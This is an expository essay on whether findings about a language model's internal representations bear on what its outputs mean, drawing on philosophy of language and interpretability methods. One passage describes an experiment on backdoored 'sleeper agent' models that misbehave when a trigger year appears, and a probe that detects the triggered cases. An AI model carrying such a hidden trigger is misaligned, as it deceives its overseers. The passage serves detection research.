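# Whether findings about a language model's internal representations bear on the meaning of its output

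## The meaning of an output and the findings about what is inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the network's internal states represent, how they encode it, and how they produce the output text. Philosophers of language have long asked what makes a string of letters mean one thing rather than another, or anything at all. A researcher might find a state inside a model that seems to represent flying mammals, and someone might conclude from this that the word "bat" in the model's latest reply means a flying mammal. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how the methods of interpretability work and partly on what meaning is.

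### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose a chatbot prints the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." The sentence comes from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), which first attributes it to a human speaker called Sita. A model's output is the text it produces on a given occasion, so the sentence printed in this conversation is one output.

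The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words mean by the conventions of a public language. English has two nouns spelled "bat", one for the animal and one for the piece of sports equipment, and an English sentence containing "bat" can have a literal meaning with either. The dispute is about whether a string output by a model counts as a use of the English sentence. Having the same shape as the sentence is not enough. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recalls the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose track in the sand happens to spell out "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not used the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs have no literal meaning either. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that they do. On their view, when the chatbot Claude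 answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the answer has its ordinary meaning and is true. A sceptic can still accept that models output words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use "word" for a string of symbols that may or may not be meaningful, and in that sense of "word" the disagreement is about whether the model's words are meaningful.

If the output does mean something, a further question is which claim it makes. The sentence can mean that a flying mammal is stuck in the window or that a piece of sports equipment is, and the claim also depends on which window and what time are meant. Fixing the ambiguous word, the definite phrase and the tense gives what is said, for instance that a flying mammal is stuck in the kitchen window this evening. Only what is said, and not the sentence by itself, can be true or false.

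A further question is whether the model means what its output says. Speaker meaning is what the producer of a sentence intends to convey by it, and it can differ from what is said. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 pm. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at 7 pm has followed what the doctor said, but he meant that Mary should receive it at 6 pm.

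For the chatbot, the third question is whether the system itself intends to convey that a flying mammal is stuck somewhere. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers, and Stone and Stojnić likewise set aside whether Claude itself means anything about Madrid. It seems possible that the output has a meaning and makes a definite claim without the system meaning it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call that position hard to maintain, since they think only a producer's intention can select one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

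Disagreements of this sort belong to metasemantics, the theory of what makes an expression mean what it means. Semantics states the meanings, with one entry for "bat" the animal, another for "bat" the equipment, and rules for building the meaning of a sentence out of its words. Metasemantics explains why those entries are correct, perhaps because of a convention among speakers, the history of the word, or something in the speaker's mind. Grindrod also separates a metasemantics of mental states from a metasemantics of linguistic items. This distinction matters for language models because the internal states that researchers measure are different from the sentences that users read.

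### How a transformer gets from text to output

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a neural network architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer operates on numbers, so the text must first be converted. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into common pieces called tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Each token has an identification number, which selects a fixed list of numbers, or vector, called the input embedding. The input embedding for "bat" is the same in an article about caves and in a cricket report.

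Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes the letters b, a and t in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, so the vector cannot determine which kind it is. This is true of the input embedding, where the computation begins, but not of most of the network.

From there the vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ roughly as

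h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h is the vector at a position. The attention term brings in information from other positions. It is a weighted sum of transformed versions of their vectors, and the weights depend on how well the vectors match under transformations that the network has learned. The MLP term (for "multilayer perceptron") comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The running total has the name "residual stream". The numbers that the network computes at one point inside it, while it processes a given input, are an activation.

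Because of the attention terms, the vector at a word soon depends on the words around it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Grindrod explains that older programs like Word2vec, from 2013, used a single vector for "bank", whether the word referred to a riverbank or a financial institution.

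In chatbots, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the words "stuck in the window" cannot affect the activation at "bat". Any information at that position that distinguishes the animal from the equipment must come from the earlier conversation or from the word "A", which provides little evidence either way.

After the last layer, the network turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. The probability of a whole sequence is thus a product, as Schüle sets out:

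P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

The main training adjusts the network's weights to better predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers usually then train the network further, for example on human ratings of its answers.

The sampling procedure draws the token "bat" from probabilities that the network computed at the previous position. The network computes the activation at "bat" itself only after the word is in the text, and uses it to predict the words that follow. "The state behind the word" could therefore mean either the state that led to the word or the state that resulted from processing it, and a researcher could find the animal sense in one but not the other.

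### What a probe, a feature and an intervention measure

A toy model with activations of three numbers is enough to show how the main methods work. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and all the figures here are invented.) A researcher collects sentences in which "bat" plainly names the animal and sentences in which it plainly names the equipment. She records the activation at "bat" in one layer and takes the average of each group:

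- animal sentences: (3, 1, 2)
- equipment sentences: (−1, 1, −1)

Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0, 3), a vector of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), a direction of length 1. An activation's projection onto this direction is how far the activation lies along it. To find it, the researcher multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The projection is 3.6 for the animal average and −1.4 for the equipment average, so the halfway mark is 1.1. When the chatbot prints its sentence, the activation at "bat" is (2, 5, 1), and its projection is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. This is above the halfway mark, so the researcher records "animal".

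She has built a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Many researchers fit their probes by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages, but they use them in the same way. If the probe is accurate on sentences she didn't use to build it, the activations carry information that distinguishes the two uses of "bat", but this does not show that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

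A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders go about it the other way round. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and then rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, often respond to several unrelated things. In the toy model, suppose the dictionary contains the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) and also (0, 1, 0). The activation (2, 5, 1) is then approximately

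2.2 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 5 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.76, 5, 1.32)

which misses the true vector by a distance of 0.4. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training reduces the squared error (0.16 here) plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients (7.2 here), and the penalty is what keeps most coefficients at zero.

The coefficient 2.2 measures how much one direction contributes to rebuilding this activation. A person or another model labels the direction afterwards by looking through the texts on which the coefficient is largest and writing down what they have in common, perhaps "flying mammals". A feature is a pattern or direction of this kind that researchers treat as a unit and label with a content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for the component inside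 the model and for the property in the world, and they recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". In this example, the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) is the vehicle and, if the label is right, flying mammals are its content.

In a causal intervention, unlike in either of these methods, the researcher changes an activation and observes how the output changes. In the toy case, she could subtract 3 times the direction from (2, 5, 1), which gives (−0.4, 5, −0.8), and then run the rest of the network. The projection falls from 2.2 to −0.8, on the equipment side, while the middle number, which may carry different information, stays at 5. If the text continues with "Its", and the edit makes "wings" less probable as the next word and "handle" more probable, the output depends on where the activation lies along that direction.

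In a widely used variant, the experimenter replaces an activation with one from another run. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts, about the capitals of France and Germany. The experimenter stores the activations from the French prompt and inserts one of them while the model processes the German prompt. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the component it came from carries information that helps to produce the answer. This makes interventions stronger evidence than probes, but Barez and colleagues warn that one edit may change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route that has little to do with the mechanism the researcher had in mind.

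### From a measurement to a meaning

Suppose someone argues from the projection of 2.2 that the chatbot's sentence is about a flying mammal. They first infer from the measurement that the internal state represents flying mammals, and then infer from this that the output is about a flying mammal. The second step needs another premise, the linking premise, to get from "this internal state represents X" to "this output is about X". Discussions of interpretability results tend to leave this premise unstated, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention in the human case.

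The two steps require different theories. The first requires an account of what gives an internal state its content, which Williams and colleagues call a theory of content, because an activation can correlate with a property of the input without representing it. The second requires an account of what gives a printed word its meaning, and of how much that meaning depends on the internal states of whatever produced the word.

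The first step can fail even if the linking premise is true. If the animals in the researcher's training sentences always appeared at night and the equipment always in daylight, her direction may track the time of day. The projection of 2.2 would then be a sign that the conversation has an evening setting, and the label "animal" would be a mistake. It might still be true that if the state had represented a flying mammal, the output would have been about one, but the researcher would not have shown that the state represented one.

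An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2024, described by Barez and colleagues, shows how easily a detector can succeed. It used "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears in the prompt. The experimenters took prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other, much as in the toy example. The prompts did not have to concern the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector is therefore an excellent alarm, but its accuracy is weak evidence that this particular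 direction represents danger or an intention to misbehave.

The linking premise can fail even when the first step holds. Williams and colleagues mention an internal state that encodes the language of an input. Suppose there is strong evidence for this state, in that a probe finds it and an intervention on it makes the model switch to French. The state then represents English, and it was active and helped produce the words "A bat is stuck in the window", but that sentence isn't about English. Millière and Buckner report a real experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues edited the information in BERT, an earlier language model, about whether a word lies inside a relative clause. The edits affected how well the model matched verbs to their subjects, as linguistic theory predicts, yet sentences with correctly matched verbs are rarely about relative clauses.

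So the linking premise is too broad if it says that an output is about whatever its producer's internal states represent. A defender would have to require that the state represent the thing a particular word stands for, occur at the right moment (whether before or after the word is not a trivial choice), and play the right part in producing the word. This narrower premise is better and may even be true, but the doctor's case shows how it can be disputed. He clearly has Mary in mind, and that thought leads him to say "she", yet on Stone and Stojnić's account the nurse is right that the instruction concerned Jane. Someone who believes that the speaker's intention fixes the reference of a pronoun will reject that verdict. A brain scan would not help the two sides agree, because it could only confirm that he was thinking of Mary. Similarly, better measurements of a language model would strengthen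 claims about what its internal states represent, but would not settle whether the narrower premise is true.

An internal fact that bears on the meaning of an output may be part of what gives the output that meaning, or it may only be a sign of the meaning. A fact of the first kind has constitutive relevance. Sita's case is an example, if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about it. When she says that a bat is stuck in the window, the thought that leads her to speak contains the concept of the flying mammal, not the concept of the sports equipment, and on their account this is why "bat" refers to the animal. If her thought had contained the other concept, she would have made a different claim with the same sounds in the same room.

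A fact has evidential relevance when it is only a sign of what gives the output its meaning. Suppose a user writes, "Something is squeaking and flapping upstairs, what is it?" and the chatbot replies with its sentence about the bat. Suppose also that the question and the conventions of English are together enough to determine that the reply is about an animal. The network computed the activation at "bat" partly from that question, so a projection of 2.2 is good evidence for the animal reading. If the researcher then edits the activation until the projection is −0.8, and the model still prints the same seven words, the reply is still about an animal, but the probe result is now misleading.

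That experiment would have produced the same numbers if a model's internal states helped to constitute the meaning of its output, but in that case the edit might have changed what the sentence meant. Whether internal states do play this role is a metasemantic question. Many philosophers approach it from externalism, the view that reference depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of a word. As Grindrod notes, externalism gives outside facts only some role in determining meaning, and it leaves open how large a role facts inside the model play.

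## The view that public language and its history fix the meaning

The case for externalism starts with human speakers who know very little about what they are talking about. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, a logic student who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in an article that reads, in full, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke believes it and texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

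Luke's text is false because Peano did not prove arithmetic incomplete. Many philosophers once held a view of names that implies the text is true. They thought that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and Gödel is the person who did that, so on this view Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel. A defender of the view might say that Luke is relying on a less substantive belief, such as that the man's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, reply that both men might have gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and received their present names only later, in which case Luke's text would still be about Peano.

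In Kripke's own picture, someone first names a thing, other people pick up the name from that person, and it spreads through conversations and books. A speaker who uses the name refers to the thing named at the start of this causal chain, whatever the speaker believes about it. Luke joined the chain by reading one line of text.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about common nouns. Suppose an English speaker can't tell an elm from a beech, and believes nothing about elms that he doesn't also believe about beeches. He still says something false if he points at an elm and says "This is a beech". So his two words refer to different trees, and his beliefs can't explain the difference. The history of the words again explains part of it. Putnam argued that deference explains another part, since ordinary speakers mean by "beech" whatever tree the experts use it for.

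Suppose developers train a language model on the article Luke read, and the model prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". A sceptic may object that the model has processed only strings of letters, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training data have a history, because people wrote them while using "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model has no access to this history, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks that the name leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

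They do not claim to have shown that the model's word refers. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, as Luke does and Putnam's ant doesn't. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would probably accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being with thoughts and intentions, and the case doesn't show that he could refer without them.

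The history of a word also has to be connected to the model's new output. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that reference looks too thin if it is only a link from an output back through the training data to an object. Externalists who write about language models have proposed several ways to explain the connection, some of which require much more of the model than others.

### How a model could inherit the reference of a name

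Kripke thought that a name keeps its reference along the chain only if each person who receives it intends to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name would be causally connected to the emperor but would not refer to him. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), grants that language models have no intentions but argues that their design preserves reference anyway, because developers build them to apply words in just the same way as the training texts do.

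Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words exactly as people do. A training text may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or someone apologising. A model without perception can't do the first, and Koch doesn't credit models with the sophistication needed for the second. But Koch may not have to deny these differences. He needs names to keep their referents, and a blind speaker who has never seen a beach ball can still talk about one. Green leaves open whether it would be enough for models to use words largely as people do.

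*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, another reply to Koch, raises a more basic objection. It argues that training uses internet posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer without caring what either of them meant. If so, the model never takes over a name from anyone. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, but its description of the basic training is roughly right. Even so, this kind of training may not break the chain. A photocopier responds only to the light and dark areas on a page, and the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

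*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nevertheless concludes that a model's names can refer, because its designers intended it to give true answers, just as the makers of a thermostat intended its display to give the temperature. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem with relying on the creators' intentions. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model produced meaningful text.

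Green's own proposal requires neither intentions nor a separate chain for each name. He takes from J. L. Austin the idea of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks, and the words keep their Swahili meaning. Dust that settled on a floor in the same shape would not be words, because grammar played no part in producing it. Green argues that language models meet this undemanding condition. His proposal has the advantage of covering words like "every" and "if", which no one introduced by pointing at something. But the history of Swahili still has to supply the particular meaning of "mbwa". Sensitivity to grammar can't do so, because another language could have the same vocabulary and grammar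 but different meanings.

Grindrod turns instead to Gareth Evans, who thought that a name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Some of the information may be false. Evans distinguished the producers of a practice, who can recognise the thing and add information about it, from the consumers, who rely on what the producers supply. Everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today is a consumer, but can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too but, unlike people, are never producers.

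To be a consumer, a model must have stored the information that goes with the name. Grindrod's evidence is partly that models answer questions about named things flexibly, rephrasing and adding detail. He also cites experiments that used prompts to test whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all early language models, could sort names into types, for example "Barbara" as a person and "NHS" as an organisation. The results were promising, but a model can sort "Barbara" correctly without having information about a particular Barbara, so the flexible answers are better evidence. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a practice, mainly to deal with names that have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement, so such names become a problem for him.

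Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, develop a different part of Evans's work. They imagine a program, SmartCredit, that receives a mass of data about a woman called Lucie and rates her as a high risk. They argue that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it receives in training. The rating is therefore about Lucie if most of the important data comes from her, even if none of that data is true of her. Her fitting the data can't be what makes the rating about her, since some of the data may be wrong.

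This allows reference to change over time. In an example from Evans, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of what they associate with the name, and eventually its referent. Some facts count more than others in determining which source is dominant, and Cappelen and Dever think that dominance depends in part on what the people interpreting the system care about.

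### Copying and derived meaning

Names are the easiest case for these accounts. But language models also produce whole sentences, many of them new, and a sentence can be meaningless even if every word in it refers to something or has a use.

Grindrod also draws an account of sentences from Ruth Millikan, who treats words and grammatical forms as devices that people keep reproducing because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. The function of the declarative form, for instance, is to give hearers true beliefs. A token gets its function from the lineage it belongs to, whatever the speaker was thinking and even if the token fails to perform that function on that occasion. Grindrod suggests that a language model's tokens belong to the lineage because training makes the model sensitive to the conditions in which people have used each expression. A word's function therefore helps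 to explain why the model reproduces it where it does. He contrasts this with a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it and probably captures too little of how people use words for their functions to explain its choices.

Lederman and Mahowald offer the more detailed account, which starts with copying. They say that when a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has basic meaning, which by their definition only a producer with beliefs, desires and intentions can give it. The same sentence in a printed copy of the book has derived meaning, which it has only because it comes in the right way from other meaningful text. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of the book and into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

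A unigram model copies single words at random from its training data. By extreme luck, it might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would have a derived meaning but that the whole string would not be a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the process supplies the "glue" that connects the words to one another, as the original author did.

They next imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. From the sentence about Shakespeare it produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and, they think, meaningful. The program takes its words from earlier text and preserves the structure of the original sentence. But preserving grammar isn't enough in general, as they show with the grammatical nonsense "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They propose that even a model's new sentences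 can have derived meaning if the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, and so passes intelligibility on to its output.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test for derived meaning: a model trained on intelligible text would produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Current language models very probably meet both conditions. Lederman and Mahowald are not convinced that all of a model's output has derived meaning, mainly because models can make up names.

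Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because Carson wrote it with certain intentions and the machine preserved her text. A careless handwritten copy with enough mistakes would not preserve her meanings. If an ant's trail looked like a sentence, a photograph of it would mean nothing, since the trail meant nothing. They don't think that language models preserve meaning in this way, and they argue for this using a kind of case that externalists themselves made famous.

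### The same model on two planets

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about the liquid they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If an Earth speaker visited Twin Earth and said "There is water in this glass" about a glass of XYZ, she would be wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the reply that the word changed its meaning once chemists had analysed the liquid, because the chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

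The case extends to language models. Suppose that people on the two planets have written the same texts, letter for letter. (Modern texts would differ where they mention the chemistry, unless chemists on Twin Earth write "H₂O" for XYZ.) Developers on each planet build a transformer with the same design, start it from the same random weights and train it on the texts in the same order. The two trained models then have identical weights.

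Give both of them the same prompt, and every activation is the same. A probe that detects talk of water on one planet works equally well on the other. A sparse autoencoder finds the same directions, and any causal intervention changes both outputs in the same way. But when each model prints "Water covers most of the planet", the sentence from Earth is about H₂O and the sentence from Twin Earth is about XYZ, provided that the models' words refer at all. If the internal facts I were enough to fix the reference R, there would be a function f such that

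R = f(I)

for every model. Here I is the same for both models and R is different, so there is no such function.

Other histories also lead to the conclusion that internal facts do not settle what an output refers to, or even whether it refers. Grindrod mentions a corpus in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions have no relation to anything in the world. If such a corpus matched English letter for letter, a model trained on it would print "Water covers most of the planet" and refer to nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without any training on human writing, and whose outputs would not be true. On Cappelen and Dever's view, reference could change without any change in the model if its users came to care about different parts of its information.

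Cappelen and Dever conclude that much interpretability research starts from a mistaken picture of content. They compare it to looking for a banknote's value in its molecules or threads, when the value depends on how people use the note. The methods have improved a great deal since their book came out in 2021, but this doesn't affect the argument, because a better method would still produce the same results on two identical networks.

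The argument is limited because it compares models with different histories. An object weighs less on the Moon than on Earth although its mass is the same, so mass alone does not fix weight, but mass still affects it. To show that internal facts are irrelevant to reference, one would have to hold the history constant, change the internal facts and find that the reference never changes. Researchers who study actual models are in something like this position, since all of those models were trained on text from Earth.

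Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case has the same structure as Twin Earth. They imagine that the people who wrote the training data spoke English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. The statistics of the text would be unchanged, so a model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models are sensitive only to statistical features that usually accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. If they are right, Lederman and Mahowald cannot use sensitivity to intelligibility to explain how the output has meaning, and any meaning it has is one that readers attribute to it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

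This argument seems to imply that photocopies are meaningless too, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that they are meaningful. A photocopier would produce identical copies from a page of *Silent Spring* and a page of English* with the same letters on it, so it is no more sensitive to the difference than a language model is. It's also doubtful that their case varies intelligibility, since speakers of English* would understand both the training text and the model's output as English*. The case instead varies which meaning the text has, and an externalist expects that to depend on who wrote it, as the meaning of "water" does.

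Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on English*. If a text is intelligible whenever someone could understand it in some possible language, almost any string is intelligible, and intelligibility can't determine which meaning an output has. If understanding a text requires arriving at the interpretation its producer had in mind, a model's outputs are unintelligible, because the model had none in mind. A defender of derived meaning can reply that the relevant language is the one in the training data, and that readers' interpretations have to agree with its conventions, whatever is or isn't in the model's mind. Someone who thinks that using a convention always requires an intention won't accept this reply.

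### Where internal facts return

Mandelkern and Linzen reject a thick requirement on intentions, according to which Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. They take more seriously a thin requirement, that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does. A child can have this intention without being able to say anything about reference or communities, but ants can't have it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could. If the thin requirement is correct, facts about a model's internals might help decide whether its outputs mean anything. But the intention to follow the community's use is the same for "Peano" as for "water", so finding it in a model would not show what either word refers to.

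The information associated with a name may have a larger role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of "Muhammad", the name of a famous boxer and of millions of other people. They argue that if a model has only one vector for the name, either the name has no dominant source or it always denotes the boxer, even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. But as with "bat", the model has a single vector for the name only at the input embedding. Suppose two models learn from the same text, and one keeps everything associated with "Muhammad" together while the other separates it into one cluster for the boxer and others for other people. If a name denotes the dominant source of the information associated with it, "Muhammad" in the first model's output may denote the boxer in a conversation where the second model's use of the name would denote someone else.

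This would reverse the Twin Earth case, because the history is the same and the internal facts make the difference. Those facts would be constitutively relevant even though the theory is externalist. Cappelen and Dever's wording doesn't quite commit them to this, since they speak of the information a system receives, not the information it stores. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many things have a dominant cause without representing it. The sun is the dominant cause of a sunburn, but the sunburn doesn't refer to the sun. Answering them probably requires saying that the model encodes the information and uses it to produce the name, and probes and interventions can test both claims.

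Whether a system is copying also depends on internal facts. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is meaningful when a large language model prints it but an accident when a unigram model does, although the words are the same and the training data may be too. The difference lies in how each system put the words together. It could also arise within a single system. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program samples tokens, flattens the probabilities, and at a high enough temperature the choice of each token has almost nothing to do with the words before it. A sensible sentence from such a run would be the same kind of accident.

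Lederman and Mahowald require only that a system preserve intelligibility, however it does so. A photocopy is just as readable whichever property of the ink the machine responds to. On their view, most findings about particular features would therefore not affect the meaning of an output. A finding would matter if it showed that the process as a whole no longer preserved what it took from the training text.

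None of this shows what the chatbot's sentence about the bat means, because both senses of "bat" have a history in English and appear often in the model's training data. Grindrod admits that ambiguous words need more work, and that words like "that" need even more, since pointing and tone of voice usually help fix their reference and a chatbot has little access to either. He mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later events can fix the reference of an earlier word. On this proposal, if the chatbot's next sentence were "It is flapping its wings", "bat" would have referred to the animal all along. Green accepts that the surrounding text fixes the meaning in some cases and that in others there is no fact of the matter.

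## The view that meaning needs an intention in the producer

The history of English does not determine which of its two senses "bat" has in the chatbot's sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when Sita says the same sentence, her intention determines the sense, and they base their case against language models on this. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have no such attitudes. If both premises are true, the chatbot's sentence has no literal meaning.

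### Cases where an intention seems to settle the reading

Suppose Sita sees a shape in the window, believes it is an animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what she said false. They report no survey, but the judgement is plausible. Her listeners' interpretation would make what she said true, so her intention must at least partly determine what she said. The judgement counts against the idea that context alone selects the sense of an ambiguous word, because the context here clearly favours the equipment.

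Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can sometimes borrow someone else's intention. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word "bat" has the sense the earlier speaker intended, though she may not know which sense that is. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way. A language model might do so more often, since it gets all its words from other people's text.

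Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will take "she" and "her" to refer to Maya. But if they know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they will probably take both words to refer to Sita. Either woman could also be wearing the other's glasses, which makes four readings. The example is meant to block the reply that a chatbot can't point at anyone, so its pronouns can only refer back to earlier words. All four readings remain even with that restriction.

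The word "tall" needs a comparison class. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, while the average for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention usually determines the comparison class, and that many other expressions, including quantifiers and words for taste, depend on intention in the same way.

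Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to output that contains no ambiguous or context-sensitive words. They argue that marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes have to determine which conventions apply. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would, or about the storage space in a car, as a British speaker might. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking.

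This general argument is less convincing than the particular cases. "Boot" is another ambiguous word, and it doesn't show that a speaker needs an intention to select a language when there is only one serious candidate. A defender of derived meaning would say that the language of a model's training text is the only serious candidate for its output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that convention limits what a speaker can intend a word to mean, so she can't, like Humpty Dumpty, make it mean just what she chooses. Sita can't say something about a car by telling a group of Canadians in Toronto that there is something in the boot, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise what she intends. Her listeners at the window also misunderstood her, but she had no reason to expect that they would.

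The limit also matters for the linking premise. Suppose a state that represents submarines leads a model to print "bat" in a sentence. The sentence would not be about submarines, even if the model had every attitude that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because no convention of English allows that reading. At most, an intention can determine which reading applies among those that convention and the audience make available.

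### How Bender and Koller's argument differs

An earlier argument starts from what a system can learn. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, the relation M is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, which contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. Both relations connect language to things outside it, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form (marks, sounds or bytes) doesn't get enough information to learn either relation.

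Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies without seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller think that even its successful replies made sense only because A interpreted them.

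Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, so the story is no longer an accurate prediction of what text-trained systems will fail to do. Bender and Koller could still say that a system that gives good advice hasn't learned M, but that claim would rest on their definition of meaning rather than on any failure that A could notice.

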